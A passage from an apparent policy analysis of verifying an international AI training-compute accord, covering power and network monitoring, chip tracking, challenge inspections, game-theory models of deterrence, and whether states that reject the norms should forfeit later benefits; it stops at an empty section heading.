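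Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. Let r_hi and r_lo be the highest and lowest energy that a declared operation could plausibly take, and r_cov the least that a hidden operation could take. The hidden work, as a share of capacity, can then be as large as

h × (r_hi − r_lo) / r_cov

plus an allowance for uncertain overheads such as cooling. It must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. On Nvidia A100 chips the worst case came to 1.16, so the meter could not exclude hidden work larger than the machine's entire declared capacity. (The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format.) That is an upper bound, but a schedule that Kimpson and colleagues designed to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41. Under their most restrictive conditions, which included re-running the declared work, the bound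 fell to 0.059.

If the same fractions held for a declared site with 10,000 H100s, a cheater who could hide 41% of capacity would exceed the MIRI limit in about three days. Even if the cheater could hide only 5.9%, the meter could not rule out a forbidden run spread over 20 days.

The rhythm of a data centre's power use looks more promising. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power rises and falls in a regular cycle. Inference has no such cycle because requests arrive at random. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the cycle even when its frequency drifts. Using a meter that takes only two readings a second, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of observations.

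Varying the amount of work in each cycle to an extreme degree was the only one of eight disguises that worked. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, it also required 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model. However, all the power data came from a simulation, and other machinery with a similar cycle would also trigger the detector.

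Inspectors could also make hidden training impractical, so they wouldn't need to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The link could carry text to and from customers but not the large updates that groups must exchange to train one model together. This works well against the biggest runs. Enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require much smaller groups, because 128 H100s could reach that total by themselves in under eight months.

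Article VII of the MIRI draft treaty allows limits on connections, as well as inspectors, cameras, power measurements and devices on the chips. If the agency decides that these methods cannot provide enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutdown as reliable even when every subtler check fails. At a declared site, poor monitoring technology would therefore mostly stop the owner from doing permitted work, and would give cheaters little opportunity. It is unclear whether a government would really switch off chips worth billions of dollars because a measurement was ambiguous.

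### Checking the work without seeing the secrets

The most direct check is to rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. But the work may involve secrets, such as a company's model, its customers' data or a military project, that no owner will share with a rival's inspectors.

Harack and colleagues describe a way around this. As data enters or leaves the data centre, a device computes a short string from it, called a hash, and sends only the hash to the inspectors. They cannot reconstruct the data from the hash, but they can tell if the owner later swaps in different data, because its hash would be different. The inspectors then choose some records at random, and the owner sends that data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there confirm the hashes, repeat the work and test it against the rules. The inspectors learn only whether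 it passed.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a hashing device that doesn't require either side to trust a processor supplied by the other. The inspectors worry that the owner will smuggle out results in the timing of the traffic or in unused parts of its addressing data, so the device rewrites those parts with random numbers that the two sides generate together. The owner worries that the device will leak secrets to the inspectors, so a passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive.

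Random sampling can detect false records with relatively few checks. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues give the example that 3,200 checks detect a false rate of 0.1% with 96% probability. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would use 0.8% of a year's computing time at a site with 10,000 H100s. If false records made up the same share of the log, about 400 checks would find one with 96% probability. A national stock of a million chips would require about 40,000 checks.

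This finds false records, but some hidden work may leave no record. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend "compute accounting", in which inspectors add up the chip-hours they have verified and check whether the remainder is big enough for a violation. At the site with 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.2% of the year's chip-time to rule out a single forbidden run.

Re-running an AI computation to check it can produce slightly different results, and a cheater could hide information in differences that look innocent. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose sits at the edge of the data centre, so it makes the results of hidden work hard to get out but does not stop the work itself. Someone must still check that no secret cable bypasses the device.

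### What is ready and what people have built

Inspectors, interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology. Estimates of how long the other methods would take to develop depend on where the hardware goes. Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months of focused effort. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take under two years to design and test one device, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors it. Owners could then add it to existing chips.

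New features inside the chips would take longer, because manufacturers would have to design them and it would then take several more years for the new chips to make up much of the world's stock. A rival would also have trouble trusting these features, because nobody can examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Some leading chips already have "confidential computing", which lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

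Estimates of cost are vague. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with relatively little spent on parts. That estimate gives little indication of the price of equipping every large data centre. Harack and colleagues leave the cost and difficulty of network monitoring at full scale as open questions.

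Some of this equipment is now in trials. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects from 2026. Amodo, the hardware firm that hosted the H200 in both probe experiments, is building a pilot system that taps the network of a rack of H200s and re-runs its work. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test site with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring there, controls the test plan and publishes its failures and successes. These descriptions come from the companies themselves and include no results. Still, Baker and colleagues say the technical layers need this kind of attack by an independent team, which a small laboratory experiment cannot provide.

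### Looking for chips that nobody declared

The best place to find undeclared chips is the factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory used with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Article VI of the MIRI draft treaty would have the agency track each AI chip from fabrication to installation, and halt production wherever it cannot do so. If this works, inspectors will have to search only for chips bought before the accord began.

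That older stock is a serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would leave around a million unaccounted for. Anyone who gathered one in a thousand of those untraced chips could pass the MIRI limit in about a month.

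States can search for hidden sites with national technical means, such as satellites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Cooling equipment reveals a site that size, because it needs tall cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same sort of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container whose cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records wouldn't distinguish that container either, since millions of ordinary businesses use as much power.

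The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which a classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do much better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Small sites are the weakest point in the scheme for monitoring the MIRI limit. A thousand chips, or even a single container of a hundred, can break the limit within a year, and satellites would probably miss both. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips rather than buildings, partly for this reason. They also warn that better distributed training methods may let many small sites act as one.

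Insiders may notice activity that satellites miss. Article X of the draft treaty bans retaliation against whistleblowers, cancels contracts that would silence them, and requires parties to offer them asylum or similar protection. Whistleblower programmes are easy to start, but Baker and colleagues point out that their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A site with a hundred chips might have only a few staff, all chosen for loyalty.

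A credible tip can lead to a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. A majority of the agency's executive council must approve it, and the host state must then let the inspectors in within 24 hours. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. A day is long enough to stop a training run and erase the data, but probably not to remove thousands of chips and their cooling equipment from a watched site. The inspectors would not need to prove what the chips had been used for, because having more than 16 H100-equivalents at an undeclared site would itself breach Article V.

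The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory, unless the council changes the number. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that are large enough to hold a hundred H100s. Inspectors could not find a small hidden site by visiting likely buildings, so they would depend on good leads. Both the state requesting a visit and the state receiving it must approve each inspector. This protects against spies, but it lets an uncooperative host delay the visit unless the agency has agreed lists of inspectors in advance.

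### What outsiders can learn about an open rejecter

Most of these methods require the other side's consent, which a state outside the accord has no duty to give. The draft treaty forbids parties to hide their sites from each other's satellites, but non-parties are free to hide theirs. Article X encourages parties to look for dangerous AI work in non-party states and to support each other's efforts, but doesn't require them to.

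| Question | A party that cooperates | An open rejecter that admits no inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips does it have? | A register, checked by counting and against factory records | An estimate from sales records, satellite images and power use |
| What are the chips running? | Power and network measurements, and re-running of samples | What it announces, and what spies or defectors report |
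| Does it have small hidden sites? | Whistleblowers and challenge inspections | Spies and defectors only |
| How capable are its models? | Tests of the models it declares | Tests of whatever it releases |

Other governments can roughly estimate the computing capacity of a country that openly rejects the safety norms, but they can learn much less about how it uses that capacity. If satellites show a new 10-megawatt data centre, other governments know that the site could pass the MIRI limit every three days, but they cannot tell from the images whether it is training a dangerous system or answering customers' questions. Harack and colleagues think that spying and cyber operations may reveal important facts, but would not provide reliable, continuing access to all the computing in a rival's data centres.

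An open rejecter may announce what it is training, but it could exaggerate to look powerful or play down a project to avoid a reaction, and outsiders would have little to check the claim against. This uncertainty matters most when the accord's parties are deciding how severely to respond, because the same building might justify anything from a protest to an emergency response, depending on what is being trained inside.

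If a state leaves the accord after several years, the other members still have its last register and perhaps years of power readings that show how it normally used its chips. The register would be no more than 90 days old when the state left, if it had followed the rules. This information becomes less useful as the state buys or moves hardware. If a state never joined, members have only estimates.

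A party to the accord that refuses to admit inspectors can hide evidence from them. But Baker and colleagues note that an accord can define non-cooperation as itself a violation, and that inspectors may presume the refusal hides a more serious one, as nuclear inspectors do. This presumption does not apply to a state that never promised to cooperate.

### What counting chips misses

Even a perfect register would count only hardware, and a dangerous model needs less hardware as algorithms improve. If developers needed only a tenth of the computation, the limit would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP to prevent the same model. The register's threshold would also have to fall, and inspectors would have to look for even smaller groups of chips. The draft treaty lets the head of the agency lower the limits immediately in an emergency, subject to the council's approval after thirty days, but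 finding all the chips covered by the new limits would be much harder than changing them.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit was lowered, the search for hidden sites would fail well before the checks on declared sites or factories. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards. MIRI thinks most of these are too weak to need monitoring for now, but Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful ones are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. If inspectors had to monitor these cards too, they would have to track products that shops sell to the public.

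The draft treaty would try to verify its limits on research by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in some organisations. These methods are more intrusive than counting chips but could still miss a new algorithm that needed only a few people and a modest number of experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how governments might check such limits, and acknowledges that this work could also guide evaders.

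A limit on training also does nothing about harm from models that stay below it or that developers finished before it took effect. A criminal can use an existing model to attack a computer network without training a new one. Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors prove a model used fewer operations than the limit, somebody must still show that the limit addresses the danger.

Governments could instead test what a model can do. Inspectors would have to confirm that the tested model is the one in use, and run the test without exposing the owner's model or the inspectors' questions. Confidential computing might help with both. The tests themselves are a harder problem. MIRI judged in March 2026 that AI capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them, so a model that passed every test might still have a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to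 look for.

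## When keeping the accord pays better than breaking it

Catching a violation changes a government's behaviour only if the government expects unpleasant consequences. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and do not specify what response would deter anyone. Simple algebra shows how large the response must be, and why a state that announces its breach needs different treatment from one that hides it.

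### Deterring a secret cheat

Suppose a party to the accord is considering a forbidden training run. Count everything relative to compliance, so that complying scores zero. If nobody notices the run in time, the party gains G, which covers whatever money, military strength or prestige the new system brings. If inspectors catch it and the other parties stop the run, it ends up worse off than a state that complied by an amount L, which covers wasted effort, lost trade and any penalties. With p as the chance of detection, cheating is worth on average

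(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is below zero, so that complying is the better choice, when

p > G / (G + L)

With G = 10 and L = 30, p must exceed 10/40, or 0.25. Only the ratio of L to G matters. If the loss equalled the gain, inspectors would need a better than even chance of catching the run. If the loss were nine times the gain, a chance just above one in ten would be enough. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for weak inspection, if a potential cheat believes they will be imposed.

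In the formula, p is the chance that the others detect a violation while they can still respond. Baker and colleagues point out that p is roughly the chance of detection by the weakest check, because a rational cheat picks the route where inspectors are least likely to look. A 90% chance of catching hidden training at a declared site does not help if the cheat can use a small undeclared site with a 10% chance of discovery.

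False alarms raise the threshold that p must exceed, because a state that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. If the parties wrongly punish a compliant state with probability f, compliance is worth −f × L instead of zero, and p must exceed (G + fL) / (G + L). In the example, a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.325.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a similar choice for two countries that have both paused frontier AI. In Gan's illustrative numbers, each country gets 2.5 from complying, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered, and 1.0 from an advance that the other side detects and answers. So G is 0.7, L is 1.5, and a detection chance of about 32% is enough to deter a secret advance.

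In the same example, a 32% detection rate is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 5% would take about eight times as much monitoring and cost more than four times what either country gains from cooperating. If one success could be catastrophic, a detection rate that deters a calculating government may be far too low to protect against a reckless one.

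### When the violator has nothing to hide

A party that openly rejects the accord's safety norms has already accepted detection, and it keeps its gain unless somebody stops it. L now means only the loss that the others impose afterwards, and L alone must exceed G to deter the party. If G is 10, a loss of 12 deters it but a loss of 8 does not, and better monitoring changes neither result. *The Manhattan Trap*, a 2025 analysis of the race to superintelligence, distinguishes verification from commitment because verification leaves the payoffs unchanged.

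If the members respond with exclusion, the benefits they withhold must be worth more than G to the rejecter. Only benefits that it would otherwise have received and cannot get elsewhere count. Chips that it can make at home do not count, nor does the lower global risk from other countries' restraint, which the members cannot withhold from anyone. Their restraint may even increase G, because a state that races while others pause has less competition.

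If the members might halt the project by force, the original formula applies again once the chance of detecting the project is replaced by the chance of stopping it.

A party that wants a forbidden run can also choose between hiding it and leaving the accord. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a hidden run. With G = 10 and L = 30, cheating in secret is worth 5 − 15 = −10. If a party that leaves openly loses only 4 from exclusion, leaving is worth 10 − 4 = 6, so the party leaves. An accord that is harsh on cheats and mild on leavers may lead would-be cheats to leave instead. That is some improvement, since the other members at least know what they face, but it does not prevent the run.

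G depends on more than the technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on how far apart the states are, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the states are about the technology, and how bad losing control would be compared with a safe victory.

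When both states consider loss of control bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest and the accord needs no penalties. When they consider it only a modest harm and are nearly level, both race. Between these extremes, each may want to pause but fear that the other will not. In another case, the leading state pauses while the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. This case most closely resembles open rejection, which suggests that the likely rejecter is a state that is behind but could still win.

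These calculations depend on the harm each government expects from racing. A leader who thinks the danger is a hoax will expect almost none and see a large gain in racing. Convincing evidence of danger would shrink that perceived gain, whereas exclusion could at most outweigh it.

### When the parties deal with each other again

A government that breaks an accord also loses the cooperation it would have had in later years. In a simple model, two states decide each year whether to observe a training limit. If both observe it, each gets a payoff of 3 that year. A state that breaks it while the other observes it gets 5 that year. The other state then abandons the limit for good, which game theorists call a grim trigger, and each gets 1 a year from then on because they are racing. Both states have a discount factor of 0.9, meaning they value a payoff next year at 0.9 times the same payoff now.

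Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting is worth 5 in the first year and 0.9 × 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 over all later years, for a total of 14, so the accord holds easily. The two options would be worth the same if the discount factor fell to 0.5.

The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship will end. A government that expects to lose power soon, or believes the AI race will be over in two years, has a lower discount factor. The 3 includes the safety and trade that the accord brings, and the 5 is the benefit of a year's head start.

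Suppose that defection has a 20% chance of winning a decisive lead, with a present value of 100, which replaces the defector's payoffs in later years. Defection is then worth 5 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 9 = 32.2, which is more than 30, so the accord fails. The margin is small, and modest changes to the assumptions would reverse the result.

| Assumption | Cooperation | Defection | Does the accord hold? |
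|---|---|---|---|
| No decisive lead | 30 | 14 | Yes |
| 20% chance of a lead worth 100 | 30 | 32.2 | No |
| 15% chance of a lead worth 100 | 30 | 27.7 | Yes |
| 20% chance of a lead worth 80 | 30 | 28.2 | Yes |
| 20% chance of a lead worth 100, but cooperation pays 3.5 a year | 35 | 32.2 | Yes |

The break-even points are a chance of 17.6% or a lead worth 89. Nobody can measure either number that precisely, and two governments could read the same intelligence and reach opposite conclusions about whether breaking the accord is worthwhile. The last row shows that extra benefits for members can offset the temptation of a lead, which is more encouraging for designers of an accord.

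Patience may help less than it seems to. If the lead yields a steady benefit each year from the second year on, a more patient government places a higher value on both cooperation and the lead. At a discount factor of 0.95, cooperation is worth 60, but the value of the lead rises from 100 to 211, bringing the value of defection to 62.4, so the accord still fails.

Slow detection can make the accord fail even when no decisive lead is possible. A state that cheats undetected for seven years gets 5 in each of those years and 30.9 in total, slightly more than it would get from cooperating. A state that openly rejects the accord gives up this advantage. If the other state responds at once, the rejecter gets 1 in the first year instead of 5, and its total falls to 28.2 even with the full 20% chance of a decisive lead. But the other state responds by racing, which protects its own position and increases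 the danger for everyone.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse a richer version of this game. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

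When the risk is low, the companies cannot sustain a safe pace because each does better by racing. At intermediate risk, the threat of a permanent race can keep both at the safe pace if that pace is worth at least as much to each company as racing. If new models stay hidden inside the companies for a while, the threat works only up to a certain length of delay. With a longer delay, a company that cheats builds a lead that its rival's response cannot undo. When the risk is high enough, the safe pace holds however long the delay.

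A delay that is safe at the start of a pause may also become too long later. In Gan's example, both countries' stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so a secret project launched later catches up sooner. The trailing country would need 12 months to reach the leader's paused position if it launched the project at the start, but only 5.7 months if it launched two years in. The monitoring needed to deter such a project roughly doubles over those two years. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating, so the accord is no longer worth having.

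Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that limit to about 32 months, and doubling it would rule out the accord from the start. A verified commitment by both sides to the same safety research would extend it to 25 months by making cooperation more valuable. All these limits depend on invented payoffs and on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is itself decisive. But in the same simulation, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first.

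### Threats that hurt whoever carries them out

So far we have assumed that the other side always punishes a breach. But no authority above states can make them do so, and punishing can harm the states that do it. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that environmental treaties work when they are self-enforcing, meaning that states join and comply because it is in their own interest. A threat to punish fails this test if the states that made it would rather not carry it out after a breach.

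The grim trigger in the example is weak because the injured state gets 1 a year by punishing a breach but could get 3 by making peace, and the offender knows it. If they restore the accord after one year of racing, the offender's total is 5 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 30 = 30.2, and the breach was worth it. If the racing lasts two years, the total drops to 28.6, and the breach was not worth it. The accord therefore depends on whether the injured state will keep punishing for a second year.

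A punishment is more credible when the punisher gains from it. Suppose a state that holds back while the other breaks the limit gets 0, and an offender can rejoin only after one year in which it holds back and the injured state does not. The offender's total is then 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3, less than the 30 it would get by keeping the accord. The injured state gets 5 in that year, so it has no reason to waive the penalty. The offender accepts because returning on these terms is worth 27 to it, compared with 10 for a permanent race, but a rejecter that prefers racing would refuse. In an AI accord, an extra training run would be poor compensation because it would add to the danger. Money or surrendered chips might serve instead.

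The threat to resume racing can also lose credibility when a race is too dangerous. In Gan's main example, a country that discovers a secret advance gets 1.0 by restarting its own programme and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. Gan then substitutes the much higher risks of the simulation's underlying scenario, in which an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leading country would then rather wait than restart, so no amount of monitoring can deter the other from breaking the accord. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be credible. At the basic cost of monitoring, the accord works only from then until about the tenth month.

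If governments agree with MIRI that a race would probably kill everyone, they will not believe one another's threats to join one. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result for high risk because a company in their model faces as much danger racing alone as it would if both raced, so it has little reason to start. In Gan's model, a lone racer can face less risk than two racers would, so racing alone can still be tempting. Both results suggest that an accord against extreme danger needs penalties other than a return to racing.

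Whether a party stops racing also depends on what it believes about its rival. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that can each stop for good but suspect that the other may never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race forever, and faster detection can at first make matters worse because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop. If a government announces that it will never accept limits and its rivals believe it, the announcement confirms their suspicion that it will never stop.

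### Models in which successful conduct spreads

The calculations above assume that governments can work out their best choice. Evolutionary game theory assumes only that actors try various strategies and tend to copy whichever does well. Its models track which strategies become common.

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts used this method in *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?* (2015). Players could agree in advance to contribute to a shared good, and anyone who broke the agreement owed compensation. If some players refused to commit, the others could abandon the project, or go ahead and pay to limit how much the refusers benefited. Both responses supported cooperation, but restriction worked better, especially in large groups. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, an overview of such research, reports that limiting free-riders' benefits led to better outcomes even when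 cooperators had to pay to do it.

This is the closest formal support for making open rejecters forfeit the benefits of later commitments, but it applies only to benefits that members can restrict. Other models rely on avoidance. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, players who propose a commitment refuse to play with anyone who turns it down. In the computer simulations in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014), cooperation collapsed when anyone could join a group and survived when every existing member had to approve a newcomer. A state can refuse to trade with a rejecter or to admit it to meetings, but it cannot avoid sharing a world with the rejecter's AI.

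*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) applies the method to an AI race. Two developers compete over about 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000 and share an income of 4 each round. Working safely costs 1 a round. Working unsafely avoids that cost and is 1.5 times as fast, but it risks a disaster that wipes out the unsafe developer's benefits.

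The two developers can commit to safety before they start, but the commitment binds them only if both agree. A developer that commits and then cheats may face a penalty that slows it down. Either an outside institution imposes the penalty or the other developer does, which slows that developer down too. A developer that openly declines to commit faces no penalty.

Developers in the model follow one of five strategies. Some work safely without committing, some work unsafely without committing, and some commit and then cheat. The remaining two kinds keep their commitments, but only one of them punishes cheats. Both work unsafely if the other developer declines to commit.

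| Chance that consistently unsafe work ends in disaster | Better for the two developers together | What becomes most common |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Openly declining and working unsafely |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Committing and punishing cheats; near the top of the range, safe work without a commitment |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work without a commitment |

Han and colleagues compare voluntary commitments with a system that punishes all unsafe work. When punishment is easy to impose and effective, the system suppresses useful risk-taking in the low-risk range. When punishment is less efficient, much unsafe work continues in the middle range. Voluntary commitments do better in both situations, although some developers commit and then cheat when penalties are weak.

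Open refusal fails in the middle range even though nobody punishes it. A committed developer that meets a refuser also works unsafely, so the refuser loses the benefit of a restrained rival. This favours a rule that lets members relax their limits when a rival does not observe them. But in the model, a disaster destroys only the risk-taker's benefits. If one unsafe system could harm everyone, relaxing the limits in response would add to the danger, and there would be much less reason to leave open refusers unpunished.

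Two papers study a related race game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players based their choices on their opponent's last move and the state of the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) includes an evolutionary benchmark in which the most common strategy depends on the maximum risk of a setback. At 10%, the most common strategy is to always work unsafely. At 60%, it is to begin unsafely and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it is to begin safely and then copy. Players can thus sustain restraint by reciprocity if the risk is high enough. Neither evolutionary model includes strategies for signing an agreement or shutting anyone out, so neither tests whether exclusion works.

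Most of these game-theory models of AI have only two players, each a single decision-maker. A real accord would have many members, and each would prefer to leave the burden of excluding a rejecter to the others. Suppose ten members supply equal shares of benefits worth 12 to a state that would gain 10 by rejecting the norm. If all ten withhold their shares, the state loses more than it gains. If two keep trading, it loses only 9.6 and comes out ahead. If those two can also replace what the other eight withheld, it loses nothing.

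## Should those who reject the norms share in later commitments?

The members of an accord may be able to remove the advantage of refusing its norms by withholding benefits, but whether they should is a separate question. Suppose ten governments limit their AI training, while an eleventh publicly refuses and builds whatever it likes. Two years later, the ten agree to share computing power, warn each other of accidents and not interfere with each other's data centres. Under a rule of forfeiture, the eleventh state gets none of this, because it gave up nothing in return. Withholding computing power is little more than ordinary reciprocity, but withholding accident warnings could hurt the ten.

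### Which benefits the members can withhold

A benefit is excludable if its suppliers can give it to some and keep it from others. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Other benefits of an accord are harder to keep from one state.

| Benefit | Can the members keep it from one state? | What withholding costs them |
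|---|---|---|
| Chips, computing time, access to models and markets | Yes, while they control the supply | Lost sales, and a stronger reason for the excluded state to build its own supply |
| Limits on their own training | No | They would have to race, which endangers them too |
| Promises not to attack | Yes, because a promise can name its beneficiaries | Little money, but more tension |
| Safety knowledge and accident warnings | Partly, until the knowledge leaks | A higher chance of an accident that reaches them |
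| Lower global risk | No | They could withhold it only by giving it up themselves |

Members can end access to computing more easily than they can take back hardware, because they can close an account at a supervised data centre the same day but cannot easily recover a chip they have sold. In a post on states outside its proposed agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests attracting members by letting them use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. Members would deny non-parties supervised chips and chipmaking capacity, and would ban imports of their AI services. A member that withdrew would have twelve months to help disable its chip clusters, so that it did not leave with the hardware, though a government leaving in order to race might well refuse.

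Safety knowledge includes test results, methods for keeping a model under control, and warnings about accidents. Members could keep a method secret for a time, but outside researchers would then have no chance to find its faults.

A state that stays out of the accord may raise the risk that the members are trying to lower. The MIRI team argues that one reckless project outside the accord could cancel out every member's caution and sacrifice.

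### The argument for forfeiture

The case for forfeiture has three premises. Members make later commitments in exchange for each other's restraint. Extending those commitments to a state that refuses restraint rewards its refusal. Excluding that state harms the members less than letting it benefit without restraining itself. If all three hold, the members should exclude it.

The premise about exchange holds for only some benefits. Scholefield and colleagues list a joint research institute and the sharing of AI technology among the inducements that researchers have proposed for joining a treaty. These benefits are part of a bargain. But Scholefield and colleagues also acknowledge that sharing the benefits of AI matters for other reasons, and that leading states may do it to win a larger share of the world market. If the members send a diagnostic system to a poor country because its people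 are ill, and not in exchange for restraint, the country's refusal to sign is a weak reason to stop.

The exchange also depends on trust, because a state that limits its AI work today may have to wait years for its share of the gains, and the leaders may no longer need its cooperation by then. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on AI agents that would refuse to breach a treaty, lists the continued enforcement of benefit-sharing promises among the main obstacles to an AI agreement. The threat of losing its share will do little to deter a government from rejecting the norms if it doubts that the leaders will keep their promises to those who comply.

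The phrase "rewarding refusal" is imprecise. Take the earlier example of a state that would lose 12 by exclusion and gain 10 by breaking the training limit. If the members share with everyone, the state gets 12 by complying and 22 by refusing. If they share only with those who comply, it still gets 12 by complying but only 10 by refusing. Universal sharing removes the material reason for restraint, but it adds no reward for refusal, since the state receives the 12 either way.

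Chips are a special case because they also increase what a state can gain by breaking the limit. A member that supplies them to a state with a forbidden training programme is helping to build what the accord exists to prevent. That is a good reason to withhold chips even when exclusion would not change that state's position.

The premise about cost is the hardest to establish. The MIRI team describes several burdens that outsiders place on members. Members must pay to monitor them, which weighs most on small countries. Less careful foreign companies can undercut the members' own, a member may secretly move forbidden research abroad, and some AI researchers may emigrate. An import ban would deal with the undercutting. But exclusion would not end the need to monitor the outsider, and it might make monitoring more expensive, because a country with few foreign business partners offers fewer sources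 of information.

Much then depends on whether other members would follow the rejecter out. Suppose trade with the rejecter is worth 2 units a year to the members, and they would lose 30 if one more member left. If sharing benefits with the rejecter raises the yearly chance of such a departure by ten percentage points, the expected loss is 3 a year, which exceeds the value of the trade, so exclusion is better. If it raises the chance by only five points, the expected loss is 1.5, so sharing is better. Nobody knows the true figure for an AI accord. It is more plausible that sharing would lead others to leave when several members are already wavering than when the rejecter is an isolated case.

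### Fair play and benefits nobody asked for

Some philosophers have defended a stronger claim that would imply the eleventh state owes the others restraint. H. L. A. Hart argued in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955) that people who restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls developed this idea into a duty of fair play. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he held that the duty applies only if the arrangement is just and the person has voluntarily accepted its benefits or taken advantage of the opportunities it offers.

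Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, the 364 other adults in your neighbourhood set up a public address system and take turns broadcasting music and stories for a day. You have sometimes enjoyed listening from your window. Nozick denied that you must give up a day when your turn comes, because you never agreed to the scheme and might prefer to have the day to yourself. Similarly, a stranger cannot throw a book into your house and then demand payment for it.

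His objection applies well to lower global risk. The eleventh state cannot avoid living in a world where ten others have slowed down, so benefiting from that does not show that it accepted anything. The objection does not apply well to chips, because a government that applies for computing time has chosen the benefit and can read the conditions first.

In *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), George Klosko replied to Nozick that people need some goods, such as national defence, whatever else they want. Such goods can create obligations for people who never accepted them, provided that the goods are worth the burdens of providing them and the scheme distributes those burdens fairly. Protection from an AI catastrophe seems to qualify, but a party that openly rejects the norms is likely to dispute both conditions. It may think the danger is imaginary, or that the limits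 fall hardest on countries that are behind in AI.

The case for forfeiture does not depend on refuting Nozick's objection, because forfeiture requires nothing from the rejecter. It only lets the members keep what they have made, which Nozick's own theory of property would allow. His objection would matter more if the members charged the rejecter for years of safety that it never requested. The two cases also differ in the harm involved, since Nozick's neighbour harms nobody by ignoring the loudspeaker, whereas a state that races to develop AI may endanger everyone. The members can object to that danger without claiming that the state is ungrateful.

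### The case against forfeiture

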